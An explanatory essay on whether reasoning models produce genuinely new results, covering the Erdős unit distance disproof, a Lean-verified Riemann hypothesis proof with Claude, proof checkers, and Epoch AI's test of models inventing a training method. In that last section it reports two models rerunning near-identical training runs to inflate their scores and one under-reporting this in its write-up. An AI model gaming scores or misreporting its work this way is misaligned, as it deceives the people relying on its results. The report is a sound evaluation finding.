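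A model can also have the right procedure but apply it unreliably. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. By this standard, o1-preview fell short on shift ciphers. It could decode them, getting 92% of probable messages right, but it got fewer than half of the least probable ones right.

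## Have reasoning models derived results that nobody had written down?

A proof of an open problem must contain some statements that the model could not have memorised, because nobody had written down a full proof before. In May 2026, a general reasoning model from OpenAI settled a famous geometry problem in a single attempt. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. But when Epoch AI, a research group, asked two strong models to invent a better way of training language models, the models made almost no progress.

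### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2*n* such pairs, but some other distances occur more often. The steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) both have length √65, because 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. Swapping the two numbers and adding minus signs gives 16 steps of this length, so a large grid has about 8*n* pairs at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts these pairs one unit apart.

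The number 65 works well because of how its prime factors, 5 and 13, behave among the Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* with whole *a* and *b*, where *i* is the square root of −1. There, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of each gives steps such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Each further prime of this kind doubles the choices but also makes the steps longer, so the grid has to be bigger. The best balance gives about

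*n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup>

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation. Most experts agreed with him.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ above zero, and for infinitely many *n*, some arrangements of *n* points have at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> unit distances.

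### The same prime in larger number systems

Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof that needs only one prime, such as 101.

A number in one of these systems has a position in each of *f* separate planes. For the Gaussian integers *f* is 1, and in the new sequence it grows without limit. The prime 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors. Using each pair *k* times allows *k* + 1 choices per pair, or (*k* + 1)<sup>*f*</sup> in total. Not every choice corresponds to a number in the system, but the choices fall into *h* classes, so at least one class contains at least (*k* + 1)<sup>*f*</sup>/*h* of them. Comparing the members of that class produces at least that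 many numbers with length exactly 1 in all *f* planes.

The points come from taking all numbers of a suitable kind that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane, then drawing them in just one plane. Adding a number of length 1 moves a point by one unit in each plane, so enough points stay within the limits. If *N* is the number of points and *E* the number of unit distances, then

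*N* ≤ *A*<sup>*f*</sup> and 2*E* ≥ *B*<sup>*f*</sup>

where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. The exponent is therefore at least about log *B*/log *A*, which stays above 1 by a fixed amount if *B* is larger than *A*. This happens when *k* + 1 > 18*r*<sup>3</sup>/π. Here *r* is a bound on the system's root discriminant, a measure of how thinly its numbers are spread, and it also limits *h*.

The argument only works if *r* stays the same while *f* grows. A 1960s theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees that suitable sequences of systems, called infinite class field towers, exist. The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which Will Sawin of Princeton later raised to 0.014.

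The model's own version was more complicated. It used several ordinary primes once each and required balancing the number of primes against the growth of *r*, which Alon and colleagues call unnecessarily subtle.

### Which ideas were new

Most of the parts were already in the literature. Mathematicians had built class field towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, and used these towers to construct error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes for a different purpose. According to Alon and colleagues, the new part was letting the size of the number system grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane.

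Their paper includes separate comments by its nine authors, who disagree about how original this was. Sawin explains that it was hard to find because, in any fixed number system, the natural generalisation of Erdős's method gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size, and had also thought of letting the size grow, but found that a daunting approach that often fails.

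Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but had no reason to look for one. Tim Gowers measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to try larger and larger number systems with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the 2010s proof of Erdős's related problem about distinct distances. Arul Shankar is more impressed, and considers the result evidence that models can have original, ingenious ideas.

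In the terms of the first section, this is a new combination of known operations. It is much harder than a new pair of string functions because the parts come from distant fields and fit together only when several quantities grow at the right rates. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues have since used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

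The result is hard to explain as retrieval of a likely answer, since most of what mathematicians had written about the conjecture supported the conjecture. The model may still have retrieved techniques from earlier work. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model using work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers, and Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas.

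### What the published reasoning can show

In its chain of thought, the model considered that the points in an extreme arrangement might require numbers of enormous degree, meaning very large number systems. It wrote that this could be "a source of possible counterexamples" and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar says that the model spent most of the chain trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that", then worked methodically towards the proof.

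The recombination hypothesis predicts exploration and building on earlier results, and these passages appear to show both. But OpenAI did not publish the raw chain. According to Quanta Magazine, it released a "rewritten summary" that two experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. So outsiders cannot count the dead ends, or change a step and see whether the proof changes with it. Gowers also says that a lot of unwritten thinking may lie behind each step.

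However, some of the work almost certainly depended on the text. The model had to work out that it needed many numbers of length 1 before it could look for primes that split, and had to work out that it needed those primes before it could look for a tower with a bounded *r*. GPT-5.5 can answer only about half of the questions that take a person three minutes without writing out its reasoning, and this proof would take a person far longer. A summary of the chain is enough to support this argument, which depends on how the parts of the proof fit together rather than on the chain's exact wording.

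### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line with real part ½. If it is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by more than roughly √*x* log *x*.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version for a family of related functions. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Rubinstein reports compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the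 theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A second, independently written checker also found no errors.

Alpöge describes a long collaboration with Claude in which each led at different times. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then took the lead, partly in an area of mathematics that Alpöge did not know well.

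The proof builds on Stepanov's method for a related problem, which makes a function vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because one cannot differentiate them. Repeating an operation called a theta lift can serve as a substitute, and Claude suggested chaining √*X* theta lifts for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

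This is strong evidence that the two together went beyond anything in the training data, but weaker evidence about what Claude could do in one chain of thought. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, so the work took more than six weeks, and a specialist chose the direction. The Lean files prove the theorem but don't show where each idea came from.

It is also too early to sort the ideas into known and new, as Alon and colleagues did for the unit distance proof. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove itself.

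### Checkers, repeated attempts and teams of agents

A proof checker can let a model complete much longer chains of reasoning. Without corrections, a model with 99% accuracy per step would almost never complete 1,000 steps. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model gets three independent tries at each, the chance of failing at any one step falls to one in a million, and the whole chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. Lean can check steps this way, but it only confirms that they are valid. The model or a person still has to find steps that lead to a useful result.

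The model did not have Lean's help with the unit distance proof. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean had verified the model's results, Bubeck said that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans do not use Lean when they reason. The model therefore had to avoid or fix any mistakes in its chain of thought itself. Afterwards, people checked the proof and improved its presentation.

"One attempt" describes the successful response, not the number of problems OpenAI tried. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Wood warns that such a success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki reports that only one of eleven independent attempts at a problem with seven main steps gave the correct answer, although together they covered most of the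 solution. Repeated attempts are therefore useful only if someone can tell which one is right. If the steps failed independently, one success in eleven would correspond to about 71% accuracy per step.

Agents can also pass partial results to one another. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. The system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts through 15 rounds of exploration and produced a 22-page draft that used the same central approach as OpenAI's model. The researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they knew that a counterexample existed. Still, the run suggests that another model could reach the idea if it could build on a lasting record of its own work.

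### A training method that two models could not invent

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether models can invent in a field where progress depends on experiments. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new method for training a language model after pretraining. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

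Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but slowed training. Comparing scores after similar amounts of time reduced the figure to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing.

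The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match the original score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among them by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text.

### Novelty or ease of checking?

Even the models that already knew about SDPO failed to match it, which suggests that novelty was not the main obstacle and that much of the difficulty lay in carrying out the research. The poor results of Sol and Fable 5 are therefore weaker evidence of an inability to invent than they first appear.

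The two kinds of work also differ in what a model can check by writing. A model can find a mistake in a proof by rereading its chain of thought, because whether one line follows from the lines before it depends only on their content. To find out whether a new training method works, the model has to run an experiment, which takes hours of GPU time and returns a score that is partly luck. A false belief about the method can therefore stay in the context and mislead the model at every later step.

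Checkable answers can also provide clear rewards during training, which is part of Kambhampati's argument that language models do approximate retrieval. Such rewards may well have helped OpenAI's model, although the company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics.

Research is even harder to check when it has no numerical score. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton project in which AI agents wrote papers on research questions. The people who had done the original research graded the papers and rejected them.

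But progress does not always speed up where results are easy to check. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that, unlike in mathematics, the public record showed no appreciable acceleration in algorithmic optimisation, where a computer can often score each attempt. METR calls this something of a puzzle, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a simple model to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried.
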